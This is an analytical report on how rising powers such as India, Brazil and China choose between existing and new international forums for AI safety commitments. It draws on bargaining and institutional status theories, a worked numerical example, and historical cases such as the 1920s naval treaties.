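# Rising powers and international AI safety commitments in existing and new forums

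## Rising powers, AI safety commitments and the forums that produce them

International AI safety commitments are promises by governments to reduce the harm that AI systems may do. Governments negotiate some in long-standing bodies, such as the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, and others in forums they created for AI alone. In February 2026 India hosted one of these newer forums, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and both the United States and China endorsed its declaration (Fortune, 2026). Five months later 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Brazil signed but India did not, according to Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026).

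India led one new forum and stayed away from another, while Brazil endorsed the New Delhi text and also joined the body in Shanghai. Because both forums are new, a simple preference for old or new institutions does not easily explain these choices. Does it matter to rising states whether a safety commitment comes from an old forum or a new one, or do they decide on other grounds, such as who wrote the text, who may lead the body, what the signatories promise and what a rival has already done? The answer matters to any government that wants India or Brazil in an agreement, because it has to choose where to negotiate.

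### Rising powers and great powers

A rising power is a state whose capabilities and ambitions are growing but which the established great powers do not yet treat as an equal. The main examples in this report are India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A state can build its own capabilities, such as an economy, an army and data centres, but only the leading states can give it great-power status, by recognising it as one of them with a matching say in making rules.

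In late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety and incidents. Ayush (2026), in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, reported an Indian official's objection the following month. Sudeep Shrivastava, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, saw a dire need for guardrails but objected to two countries settling the rules without India, "one of the leaders of Global South", and without others. In the same report, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, said that India had yet to produce a single AI safety benchmark, a standard test of how safely a model behaves. If Vatsa is right, India's technical contribution to the rules lags behind its claim to a say in them.

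China is a borderline case. It is plainly a leading AI power. *The true meaning of sovereign AI power*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, cites an estimate by the UN's scientific panel that China holds 15% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, compared with 75% for the United States and 10% for all other countries combined. The September talks suggest that Washington also treats Beijing as a counterpart on AI safety, which is a large part of recognition.

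Chinese officials still present their country as a developing one. China's Ministry of Commerce, writing about a World Trade Organization agreement on fishing subsidies, called China a "responsible developing member". China takes a similar position in AI diplomacy, where it addresses developing countries as partners and advocates for their access to the technology. Despite this self-description, China often writes the text or founds the body itself, so its conduct is much better evidence of what a founder wants than of what an invited state will accept.

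### What counts as a commitment

An AI safety commitment is a promise by states, binding or not, to reduce harm from civilian or military AI systems. The definition has to be broad because the texts differ so much. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) places them on a continuum from hard law, such as treaties and statutes, to soft law, such as declarations, guidelines and recommendations. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, has a Framework Convention on AI, which is a treaty and therefore hard law.

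The New Delhi Declaration is very soft law. In the official text from the AI Impact Summit (2026), the participants "recognize" the importance of security in AI systems and of industry-led voluntary measures. They also recognise the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. It is hard to name anything that an endorsing government must now do or stop doing, so the declaration is a safety commitment only in a weak sense. The Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI summit in 2023, was also soft law, but its supporters at least warned of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable general-purpose systems.

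International AI texts also tend to combine safety with other aims. The General Assembly listed seven topics for its new Global Dialogue on AI, beginning with safe and trustworthy systems, followed by capacity-building, which means help with computing power, skills and institutions for countries that lack them. A government may support such a package for the computing power and care little about the safety clause, so its signature alone doesn't show how much it cares about safety.

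### Steps of participation

News reports often say that a country "backed" an initiative, which can mean six quite different things: attending, endorsing, joining, drafting, hosting or founding.

Attending commits a government to very little. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), records that representatives of other countries watched the WAICO ceremony alongside the 29 that signed. A government that endorses a non-binding text goes further by supporting it publicly, but takes on no legal duty.

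Joining a forum means accepting membership, often on conditions. OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* sets out three for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental group that now works inside the OECD. An applicant must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show a proactive role in responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate qualified experts. Every existing member must also agree to its entry, and it then pays €20,000 a year. After signing a treaty, a state must ratify it before being bound. China was the first state to ratify the WAICO agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

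Summit declarations are usually drafted before most delegations arrive, so a government that first reads the text at the meeting can do little except accept or decline it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes this process at REAIM, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The Dutch government prepared and negotiated the joint text before the first summit opened in The Hague in 2023, and the South Korean government drafted its successor in 2024 after consulting other governments. The New Delhi text was also drafted in advance. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper of the Council of the European Union, shows that EU delegations received a revised draft on 10 February, eight days before the summit began.

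Countries that host AI summits influence the agenda. The British government launched the first summit to consider the security implications of the most advanced models. India organised its summit around seven themes, one of which was trustworthy AI. Others included skills, energy efficiency, science and wider access to AI resources.

A state that helps found a body can in principle shape its rules before others apply to join, but founders do not all have equal influence. India was one of the fifteen founding members of GPAI in 2020, yet Natorski reports that France and Canada dominated the partnership's organisation and that this strained its work. The six steps therefore do not form a strict order, and a state that hosts one summit may have more influence over a text than a founding member of a permanent organisation.

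### Existing and new forums

Natorski sorts the forums by whether they existed before they took up AI or states created them for AI, and by whether states outside the original group can take part.

| | Existing forum | New forum |
|---|---|---|
| **Open membership** | G7 Hiroshima Process; OECD Recommendation; Council of Europe convention; UNESCO Recommendation; UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons; UN General Assembly resolutions | GPAI; REAIM; the AI summits; China's Global AI Governance Initiative; the US-led Political Declaration on military AI |
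| **Closed membership** | EU AI Act; NATO strategy; African Union strategy; guidelines of the Southeast Asian group ASEAN; a planned Latin American and Caribbean council on AI | AI Partnership for Defence, a US-led group of military partners |

Some of these forums are open to governments that want to support commitments, but not necessarily to those that want to help write them. The Hiroshima Process began with principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, adopted in 2023. A Friends Group for other governments followed in 2024 and has grown to 54 states, including India and Türkiye, and the European Union. These governments could support the principles, but the G7 had already written them.

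The table also has only one forum that is both new and closed, so there is almost no way to compare new closed forums with old ones. Natorski's research runs to mid-2025 and predates WAICO, which would probably count as new and open. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows standards policy in China, reports that WAICO claims to admit any state.

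AI rules and the forums that produce them can each be old or new, and the two do not always match. Tallberg and colleagues distinguish three ways AI rules appear. Lawyers may reinterpret an existing rule, as when they extend the laws of war to autonomous weapons. States may add to an existing rule, as they did in 2015 when they amended the 1968 Vienna road traffic convention to deal with automated vehicles. States may also write a new framework, and the article gives the EU AI Act as an example. Natorski lists the same act under existing forums. Both are right, since an existing legislature passed a new law, but a count of "new" institutions depends on whether "new" refers to the rules or the forums.

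Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, and Tallberg and colleagues call this group of bodies a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one issue, with none above the others. A government that dislikes its prospects in one forum can take the matter to another, which is called forum shopping.

### Three cases that strain the distinction

The UN has added two AI bodies to its existing structure. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and publish one summary report a year. The same resolution created the Global Dialogue, a meeting of governments and other participants for up to two days a year. Both deal only with non-military AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and a minister led India's delegation,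 according to ANI's *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

States designed both bodies for AI, so by that test they are new. But the resolution places them "within the United Nations". The Assembly appoints the panel's experts, its president chooses the Dialogue's co-chairs, and it may reconsider both mandates when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which they came. Some of the rules are new, though. The panel and the Dialogue must each have one co-chair from a developing country and one from a developed country. Attendance alone cannot show whether a rising power came to Geneva because of the familiar UN procedure, the guaranteed co-chair position or the topic.

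GPAI moved the other way, from a separate initiative into an old organisation. France and Canada announced it in 2019, and it started work in 2020 with a secretariat hosted by the OECD. In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi under India's chairmanship, the members merged it with the OECD's own AI work. The OECD (2024) described a partnership of 44 countries "on an equal footing", and Science|Business (2024) reported that one purpose was to bring in more developing countries. Natorski still counts GPAI as new, but since the merger applicants have had to accept a recommendation that the OECD adopted before GPAI existed. That requirement and the condition about human rights amount to a values test, in which entry depends on shared political values. GPAI took on this test from the OECD, so classifying GPAI only by its founding date overlooks it.

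A simpler difficulty with the AI summits is that their newness wears off. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since late 2023, and the Swiss government plans the next for Geneva in the first half of 2027. Delegations now know roughly what to expect, although each host can change the agenda. The name has changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi.

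Classifying forums by purpose is more stable than classifying them by age. An existing forum is one that states set up for other reasons and that later took up AI, and a new forum is one they created specifically for AI. By this definition, the summits and GPAI remain new however long they last, and the UN bodies are new forums inside an existing organisation. One drawback is that an "existing" forum can have more experience with AI than a "new" one. G7 ministers, for example, have discussed AI since 2016, which is longer than any of the main AI-only forums has existed.

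### Four variables behind "existing versus new"

Comparisons of old and new forums usually mix four things that can vary separately: the forum's age, who drafts its texts, who may join or lead it, and what states promise there. The UN General Assembly and the Council of Europe both date from the 1940s, but they differ in who drafts their texts. Every UN member can take part in negotiating an Assembly resolution. The Council of Europe's members drafted its AI convention with observers, including the United States and Japan, and with six other states: Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay. India, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and China took no part in the drafting, although any state may now apply to join the convention.

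New forums differ among themselves just as much. SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to GPAI oriented towards developing countries. GPAI asks applicants to share the values in the OECD's recommendation, whereas WAICO stresses national sovereignty and "civilizational diversity". India helped to found GPAI and stayed out of WAICO, while Brazil belongs to both. The forums' age cannot explain India's choices, because states created both bodies for AI within six years of each other. Nor does it explain the contrast between New Delhi, where India hosted and the text was voluntary, and Shanghai, where China hosted and the founders signed an agreement that needs ratification. India's absence from WAICO is consistent with a dislike of Chinese leadership, caution about formal membership, or both.

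A test of whether a forum's age alone matters would compare an old forum with a new one that matches it on drafting, leadership and promises. The Hiroshima Process and the Bletchley summit come fairly close. Both date from 2023, were led by a G7 government and produced non-binding texts about advanced AI. The Hiroshima Process belongs to the G7, which has met since the 1970s, while the Bletchley summit had no predecessor. India supported both, which suggests that age mattered little to it in this case, but one country and one pair of forums are weak evidence. Nobody appears to have isolated the effect more rigorously.

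A forum's age may also work through the other variables. An old organisation's membership and leadership rules often reflect the balance of power when they were written, before today's rising powers had much say. If a rising power avoids an old forum because it cannot lead there, age has mattered indirectly, and a comparison that holds leadership constant will miss this effect. This is a reason to record all four variables for each forum and to be wary of treating any one as a rival explanation to the rest.

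### The main forums by date

The order is that in which each forum took up AI, or in which states created it.

- **2016:** G7 ministers begin discussing AI; the Hiroshima Process follows in 2023.
- **2017:** A group of government experts begins work on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.
- **2019:** The OECD adopts its Recommendation on AI, and updates it in 2024.
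- **2020:** GPAI starts work; it merges with the OECD's AI programme in July 2024.
- **2021:** UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopts its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI.
- **2023:** REAIM meets in The Hague, then in Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026).
- **2023:** The United States launches its Political Declaration on military AI.
- **October 2023:** China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative.
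- **November 2023:** The AI summits begin at Bletchley and continue in Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026).
- **2024:** The Council of Europe opens its AI convention for signature.
- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly creates the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, which first meets in July 2026.
- **16 July 2026:** The founding members sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

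## What theories of bargaining and of status predict

The main theories of how states choose between international institutions come from studies of trade, arms control and plant breeding, and most predate AI diplomacy. They fall roughly into two groups. In bargaining theories, a government compares what it would gain from an agreement with what it could get by staying out or going elsewhere. In status theories, a government also cares about how an institution ranks it, and will give up some material benefit for a better rank. A forum's age directly affects the choice in only one of these theories, but several imply that old and new forums will tend to differ in other ways that affect it.

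### Choosing among overlapping institutions

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) introduced the idea of a regime complex by studying who owns seeds and plant genes. For most of history, anyone could take and use these resources. Once biotechnology made them valuable, seed and drug companies wanted patents on the products they developed, while developing countries with many wild plants wanted a share of the profits. At least five sets of international agreements came to cover these resources, and none had authority over the others.

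Each side went to the forum that suited it. Developing countries went to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which is open to all states and where they were dominant, and in 1983 obtained a text declaring all plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States, and to a lesser extent the European Union, took their demand for patents to the trade negotiations that led to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where they could link patents to access to their markets. Membership and the chance to link issues explain these choices much better than the forums' age, since both had roots in the 1940s.

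Raustiala and Victor also found that governments took different positions in different forums. The WTO and the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have broadly the same members but adopted partly conflicting rules on intellectual property. Trade and finance ministries ran the WTO talks, while environment ministries ran the talks on the convention. A government's response to a proposed AI commitment may likewise depend on whether its foreign, digital or defence ministry receives the invitation.

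Broad negotiations with a public deadline usually ended in agreement, even when views clashed, because diplomats wrote rules vague enough to accommodate the disagreement. Small specialised forums agreed quickly when the main parties shared an interest and otherwise did nothing. If this pattern holds for AI, a fixed date should lead both summits and older forums to produce vague language that many governments can endorse. The New Delhi Declaration fits this prediction.

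The theory that gives age a direct role comes from Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013), in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*. They describe four options, which governments consider in order:

- **Use** the institution that everyone already associates with the problem, as when governments refer a new virus to the World Health Organization.
- **Select** one of several existing institutions, as when a North American trade dispute could go to either the regional trade body or the WTO.
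- **Change** the basic rules of an existing institution, for example by revising its founding treaty.
- **Create** a new institution.

In this account, governments choose the first option that is good enough rather than search for the best one, partly because they cannot foresee all the consequences of the alternatives and partly because a familiar institution feels less risky. The account therefore predicts that governments will use existing institutions most of the time and create new ones rarely, usually after a breakdown or a major crisis.

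That prediction fits AI only in part. Governments have created several AI forums since 2020 without waiting for a breakdown. One reason may be that no existing organization was the obvious place to handle AI, as the World Health Organization is for health. Another is that a summit is far easier to set up than the post-war trade system that Jupille and colleagues had in mind. Countries also differ in what they consider good enough. An OECD member may be content to handle AI there, but India is not a member and has less reason to be satisfied with an institution whose rules it did not write.

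### Leaving, threatening to leave and founding a rival

*Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) examines what happens when governments dislike an institution, cannot change it from within, and take the matter to another multilateral institution with conflicting rules.

A group of dissatisfied states needs an outside option, meaning an alternative that would serve its interests, or the old arrangement will continue. If the group has one, members of the old institution will normally offer changes because they risk losing authority over the issue. They may not make an offer if they doubt the threat to leave, since dissatisfied states have a strong incentive to exaggerate their alternatives. A veto player, meaning a state or bureaucracy that can block change, may also prefer the existing rules regardless of the threat.

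The move of patents into trade talks shows how an outside option works. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad. At the World Intellectual Property Organization, each country had one vote, and developing countries were asking for weaker standards, so rich countries moved the subject to the trade negotiations. Developing countries expected to discuss little more than counterfeit goods there. But the 1994 agreement set minimum standards for every WTO member, and developing countries had to accept it or lose the tariff cuts in the same package.

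Developing countries' numbers in an old universal forum thus protected them only until the other side found an alternative. India and Brazil could face the same problem if they used the UN to weaken a rule on advanced models. The United States and its partners could agree on the rule elsewhere and make access to chips or markets conditional on accepting it.

Morse and Keohane call this move between existing institutions regime shifting. In competitive regime creation, the dissatisfied group founds a new institution instead. Founders can limit membership to like-minded states, set up informal channels of control or design the voting rules to suit themselves. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) interpret China's new body as competitive regime creation. The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue would not qualify, because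 Morse and Keohane exclude bodies that an existing organisation creates from within.

Founding a rival institution is expensive, and members of both institutions may lose some of the gains from cooperation while the dispute lasts. According to *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling*, a group that accepts that expense and those losses shows that its objection is serious, and the other side may accommodate it later. A government's refusal to join an AI forum could therefore be an opening bid, so a single missing signature is hard to interpret.

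Morse and Keohane say they offer a concept, not an explanatory theory. Kastner, Pearson and Rector do predict what an emerging power will do, based on its outside options and whether other states regard its contribution as indispensable.

- If its outside options are poor, it **invests**, which means that it helps to pay for and maintain the arrangement.
- If its outside options are good and others can manage without it, it **accepts** the arrangement and free-rides on their efforts.
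- If its outside options are good and others need it, it **holds up** the arrangement, withholding support until it wins concessions.

*China's Strategic Multilateralism*, by Kastner, Pearson and Rector, takes account of the established powers' outside options. China's behaviour changed even within single issues. They describe a move from accepting to holding up in global finance, and from holding up to investing in climate negotiations. For this reason, their *China and Global Governance* (2020) rejects both "revisionist" and "status quo" as general labels for China.

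The evidence comes from China alone, and the theory gives quite different results for other rising powers. China has far more AI computing power than Brazil, so a rule on training the largest models depends much more on China's cooperation, and China can hold it up. Brazil would contribute little by accepting the rule. India's position is stronger on military uses of AI, or on products sold to its large population, because a rule that excluded India would leave out a significant army or market.

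New forums also matter in this theory because they improve the outside options of the states that are welcome in them. A government that has joined WAICO can demand more from the OECD or the next AI summit if others believe it could take its cooperation to WAICO instead, whether or not WAICO achieves anything.

### Why a consensus rule attracts a wary state

Under a consensus rule, one objecting state can block a decision, so the rule protects the default, meaning whatever happens if no decision is made. Morse and Keohane give an example from the UN Security Council's committee on terrorist sanctions. The committee used to need consensus to take a person off its list, so one government could keep a name there indefinitely. In 2011 the Council reversed the default for people whose cases an independent ombudsperson had reviewed. If the ombudsperson recommended removal, the committee now needed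 consensus to keep the person on the list, so the consensus rule favored removal.

When states don't agree on a rule for AI, the result is usually that no international rule exists. A government that fears constraint can accept this, since it may want to develop military AI or let its companies catch up before anyone sets limits. In a consensus forum it can attend, present itself as cooperative and block any text that would constrain it too much. Other states could outvote it in a majority forum, and in a club it might not see the draft.

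Even though any state can refuse to sign a treaty, it may still want a veto over the text. As the patent case shows, rules that others adopt can hurt a country that never wanted them, especially when the others control something it needs. A veto lets a wary state stop the text before anyone can tie export controls or market access to it.

Consensus rules make some old forums attractive to states that fear constraint, but a forum's age is only loosely related to how it makes decisions. The G20, a group of large economies, works by consensus, whereas the UN General Assembly can decide by vote. GPAI is a new forum, yet it admits applicants by consensus. That rule protects existing members and doesn't benefit a rising power that is waiting to join.

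A veto also gives a state less power when others can negotiate elsewhere. If one state blocks every text on autonomous weapons, the rest may negotiate without it. A wary state therefore has to keep its veto in the old forum and persuade others that no other forum is legitimate for the subject. A government that insists on the UN may want to keep talks where it can block them, or it may sincerely value universal participation.

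### A worked example

These invented numbers only illustrate how the considerations combine. A state values a safety rule at 10 because the rule would make other countries' AI systems less dangerous, and it puts the burden of obeying the rule at 4. Negotiators reach agreement with probability 0.3 in a universal forum and 0.7 in a club, whether or not this state joins. Influence over the text is worth 6 to the state in the universal forum, 1 as a guest in the club and 5 as a founder. If the state stays out, it still gets the safety benefit but avoids the burden.

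| | Universal forum | Club, as guest | Club, as founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Joining** | 0.3 × (10 − 4) + 6 = **7.8** | 0.7 × (10 − 4) + 1 = **5.2** | 0.7 × (10 − 4) + 5 = **9.2** |
| **Staying out** | 0.3 × 10 = **3** | 0.7 × 10 = **7** | 0.7 × 10 = **7** |
| **Better choice** | Join | Stay out | Join |

The founder joins and the guest stays out, though the club is equally new to both. A state gets the safety benefit whether or not it joins, so its choice depends on whether influence is worth more to it than the expected burden of complying. That burden is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 in the universal forum and 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 in the club. Influence in the club is worth more than 2.8 to a founder but less than that to a guest. A forum that is more likely to succeed can therefore have a harder time attracting members, because outsiders expect to benefit anyway and members expect to have to comply.

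If the club's members can keep the benefit to themselves, staying out yields 0 and joining yields 5.2, so the guest joins. It would also join under partial exclusion, as long as outsiders lose slightly more than a quarter of the benefit. AI safety agreements offer some benefits that outsiders share and others that members can withhold. If the leading laboratories stopped releasing models that help people make biological weapons, Brazil would be safer without signing anything. Members could much more easily reserve test tools, incident reports or cheap computing power for one another.

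The example also generously assumes that influence has value even if the talks fail. If influence counts only when there is an agreement, the state makes the same three choices but ranks the forums differently. The value of joining the universal forum falls to 3.6, and the state would now rather let a club reach agreement without it, which is worth 7. A government might therefore attend UN talks and still be happy to see the main agreement reached elsewhere.

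The state also does not affect the odds of agreement in this example. Suppose instead that its absence would cut the club's chance of agreement from 0.7 to 0.5. Staying out would then yield only 5, so joining as a guest would be slightly better. But the others would value its cooperation, so it could hold out for a founder's seat, as Kastner and colleagues predict for an indispensable power.

### Institutional status theory

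So far this section has treated a seat in negotiations as a way to get a better text. Rohan Mukherjee, who teaches international relations at the London School of Economics, argues that rising powers also want the seat for its own sake. A rising power is doing well under the existing international order, so it has little material reason to turn against that order, yet some rising powers do. In *Ascending Order*, Mukherjee (2022) explains this by arguing that they seek recognition as equals of the established great powers, which the rules of international institutions either grant or deny.

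LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* defines the two features of an institution that matter, openness and procedural fairness. Openness is "the ease with which new aspirants can become leaders of an institution". Procedural fairness is the extent to which the institution's rules and practices treat a rising power without bias compared with the great powers. The International Monetary Fund is relatively open because voting rights there follow economic weight, while the UN Security Council admits no new permanent members. The General Assembly, where each country has one vote, is fairer than the Security Council, where permanent members have vetoes.

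Mukherjee uses "openness" to mean access to leadership, while Natorski classifies AI forums by whether their membership is open. The Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima Process is open in Natorski's sense because it has room for dozens of states, but it is closed by Mukherjee's definition because none of them can lead the G7.

*China's status anxiety* (Mukherjee 2023) describes a fair institution as one in which governments consult one another, do not arbitrarily favour the great powers and do not single out the rising power as inferior. It counts the G20's consensual decision-making as a mark of fairness. Status theory therefore predicts that a rising power will like a consensus forum, because nobody can overrule it there. Bargaining theory predicts the same because the rising power can block decisions.

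The two features combine into four outcomes, which the chapter *Institutional Status Theory* (2022) names cooperate, expand, reframe and challenge.

| | Fair procedure | Unfair procedure |
|---|---|---|
| **Leadership open** | Cooperate, even at some material cost | Reframe: seek new rules |
| **Leadership closed** | Expand: seek wider access to leadership | Challenge: break the rules, leave or try to discredit the institution |

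In AI, the UN's Global Dialogue comes close to the first cell, since all member states may attend and one co-chair must come from a developing country. If a summit series consulted everyone but let only rich countries host, rising powers would ask for a turn as host. A treaty body with a rotating chair might still forbid new countries to train the largest models while letting existing producers continue, and rising powers would then try to rewrite that rule. If the existing producers also kept the chair, the theory predicts open defiance from rising powers.

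The Hiroshima Process is hard to reconcile with Mukherjee's theory, which suggests that a status-conscious India should at least have asked for a share in the leadership before lending its support. Instead, India joined the Friends Group. Mukherjee could reasonably reply that his theory concerns the core institutions that manage international cooperation and conflict, and that a voluntary code for AI developers is hardly one of those. But that reply would also put many other AI forums outside the theory.

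In this theory, a forum's age indirectly affects the status it offers, in two opposing ways. A new forum still has leading positions to fill, while established powers often hold those in an old one. But recognition is worth more in an institution that the great powers already take seriously. Mukherjee adds that status is scarce, since a club loses prestige as it grows. Membership of a new body that admits any state may therefore bring little status, even if leading that body brings more.

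Mukherjee tested the theory on three historical cases: the United States and the laws of naval warfare, Japan and naval arms control, and India and nuclear non-proliferation. In each case, the country and the subject stayed the same while the institution changed over time. This is a stronger design than comparing India in one AI forum with Brazil in another, but no AI forum has existed long enough, with enough changes to its leadership rules, for a closely equivalent study.

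Openness and fairness are hard to judge even with good evidence. The Security Council is closed to India but open to China, which has a permanent seat, so it needs a different score for each country. In the LSE Review of Books interview, Mukherjee placed maritime law among the partly fair or open areas that China wants to reform, but in 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Rohan Mukherjee* (2023), he listed the law of the sea with human rights as an area where China sees unequal treatment and tries to undermine the rules. Anyone applying the theory to AI should score the forums before seeing how countries behave in them, because if they settle the scores afterwards, no behaviour can prove the theory wrong.

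### Its roots in social identity theory

The theory adapts social identity theory, which comes from social psychology and describes how people deal with belonging to a group of inadequate status. Ward's (2023) review of *Ascending Order* summarises the three strategies that social identity theory identifies. In social mobility, a person tries to move into a higher-status group. In social competition, the group tries to do better by a standard that both it and the dominant group value. In social creativity, the group reinterprets the standard to rank itself higher.

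Mukherjee applies these ideas to states. A state pursuing mobility cooperates with an institution in the hope of entering the great-power club, while a state pursuing competition breaks the institution's rules or withdraws. Ward objects that this second definition changes the original meaning of competition. Competing by a shared standard is very different from rejecting the rules, and the psychological research Mukherjee cites does not support treating them as the same.

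Ward's more damaging objection is that breaking the rules or walking out could just as easily bring a state isolation as recognition. As he explained to the National Academies in the United States, a state cannot achieve status alone, because others must grant it. He finds that the case studies never show defiance raising a country's status. This weakens the claim that challenging an institution is an effective route to status, though governments may still do it out of anger or in the mistaken belief that it will work.

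Ward also criticises the assumption that each state acts as a single rational actor. He argues that Mukherjee's own account of Japan shows how exclusion by the Western powers strengthened militarists against moderates at home, a process the theory leaves out. This omission would matter for AI too, because a government might refuse a foreign-drafted commitment that its voters or technology companies dislike, even if its diplomats were satisfied with their place in the forum.

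Mukherjee concentrates on recognition by the great powers, while *Challenges from Below*, a 2021 working paper, argues that recognition by smaller states matters. It reports an automated analysis of 8,581 Chinese foreign ministry documents from 1978 to 2018, in which provocations from smaller states triggered most of China's complaints about its status. If deference from smaller states matters this much, leading a forum of developing countries can bring status even when Washington ignores the forum. The study covers only China, and public complaints may reflect which countries Beijing felt free to criticise more than whose respect it wanted.

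"Status" is an ambiguous term. MacDonald and Parent, in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, find that the standard definition contains a hidden contradiction between standing (a country's rank) and membership (belonging to a group). India can be a full member of an AI partnership and still rank far below the United States in computing power, so a seat would satisfy a desire for membership but do little to raise its standing.

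### Justice, influence and the cases that separate them

Oates (2023), in a review of *Ascending Order*, finds Mukherjee's historical evidence convincing but suggests that rising powers may want a just order as much as status or security. He points out that in all three historical cases they criticised the principles behind the institutions as well as their own place in them. Americans disliked the monarchical principles of nineteenth-century Europe, Japan objected to racial discrimination and India spoke of "nuclear apartheid".

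A government excluded along with many others would make the same complaint whether it wanted justice or status. The two motives would lead to different responses if the great powers offered that government a private exception. Suppose the United States and China invited only India into their channel on AI safety. A government that wanted status would have good reason to accept, while one that wanted justice would ask why Indonesia and South Africa were still outside. Sudeep Shrivastava's objection to the two powers settling the rules without India and others is compatible with both motives.

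Mukherjee's reading of India supports the status theory. In the 9DASHLINE interview he says India now wants the privileges of the great powers for itself, which leaves little room for solidarity with other excluded countries. This is an expert's judgement of Indian foreign policy in general, and it doesn't settle what India wants from AI rules. Still, it is a reason for caution when an official speaks for the Global South.

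Status is much harder to separate from influence. The founder in the worked example gains control over the text, and would also gain recognition. The guest that stays out may be free-riding, or may feel insulted. Its tone is only weak evidence, because although a contented free-rider has no reason to protest, a state holding out for concessions will complain as loudly as one whose pride is hurt. The offer that ends the refusal is better evidence. If computing power is enough, the state was probably bargaining over material benefits. If it wants the chair, even one with no power over the text, status is the better explanation.

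Mukherjee accepts that China's choices depend on outside options, domestic politics and material interests as well as status. The useful comparison is therefore between a state that gives status no weight and one that gives it some, and the invented numbers can show where the two would act differently.

Suppose the burden of obeying the rule is 9 instead of 4. The founder now gets 0.7 × (10 − 9) + 5 = 5.7 from joining and 7 from staying out, so a state that cares only about material results and influence will decline, but one that also values equal recognition at more than 1.3 will join. If the burden is 4 again and the club offers its guest computing power worth 3 for joining, the guest gets 8.2 from joining and 7 from staying out. The first state will accept, but a state that rates the loss of dignity from being a guest at more than 1.2 will refuse.

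Both have rough parallels in history. In the early 1920s, Japan accepted tighter limits on its warships than Britain and the United States did, which Mukherjee attributes to its wish to remain in the great-power club. LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* (2022) cites the Declaration of Paris of 1856 as an example of the opposite case. The United States had earlier proposed a treaty to outlaw private warfare at sea, and European states rebuffed it. Britain and France then adopted the American principles and added a ban on privateering, the use of licensed private ships in war. The United States refused to sign, which Mukherjee considers to have been against its own interest.

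The second example is ambiguous because the United States had a small navy and relied on private ships, so the ban gave it a material reason to refuse as well as a grievance about who wrote the rules. Refusals of AI agreements could be ambiguous in the same way. If India declined a profitable agreement that admitted it only as a guest, researchers would need to check that no clause threatened its companies or armed forces before they attributed the refusal to status.

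The table lists what each group of theories predicts for offers a rising power might receive. In the second column, bargaining means comparing material results and influence, without valuing recognition itself.

| Offer to a rising power | Bargaining theories | Institutional status theory | Do they part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A place in a universal forum with a consensus rule | Join, and block costly texts | Cooperate if leadership is open; otherwise seek wider access to it | Hardly |
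| A founder's seat in a new forum | Join if influence is worth more than the expected cost | Cooperate if the procedure is also fair | Hardly |
| A guest's place in a club with a costly rule and shared benefits | Stay out and free-ride, or hold out for concessions if indispensable | Seek access to leadership, or challenge the club if its procedure is also unfair | Only in what would end the refusal |
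| A voluntary text that others have written | Endorse, since it costs almost nothing | Ask for a part in the drafting first | Somewhat |
| A new forum slightly better than an adequate old one | Stay with the old one, according to Jupille and colleagues; move, if the state compares every option | Prefer whichever has more open leadership and fairer procedure | Yes, and age can matter directly |
| A costly commitment that confers equality | Decline if the cost exceeds the material gain and influence | Accept, within limits | Yes |
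| A profitable commitment that offers only guest status | Accept | Refuse, or demand an equal place first | Yes |

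## Earlier agreements on weapons, space and cybercrime

Rising powers received similar requests long before AI. Other governments asked Japan to accept a smaller navy in the 1920s, India and Brazil to renounce nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and later most of the world to accept European texts on space and computer crime. Most of these agreements are old enough to show whether states that accepted them stayed in and whether states that refused later joined.

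### Japan and the naval treaties

The United States called the Washington Conference of 1921–22 as a new forum outside the League of Nations. American officials opened it with a detailed plan, so Japan negotiated over a proposal it had not written. The resulting treaty fixed total battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. In return, the two larger powers agreed not to add fortifications to most of their bases in the western Pacific.

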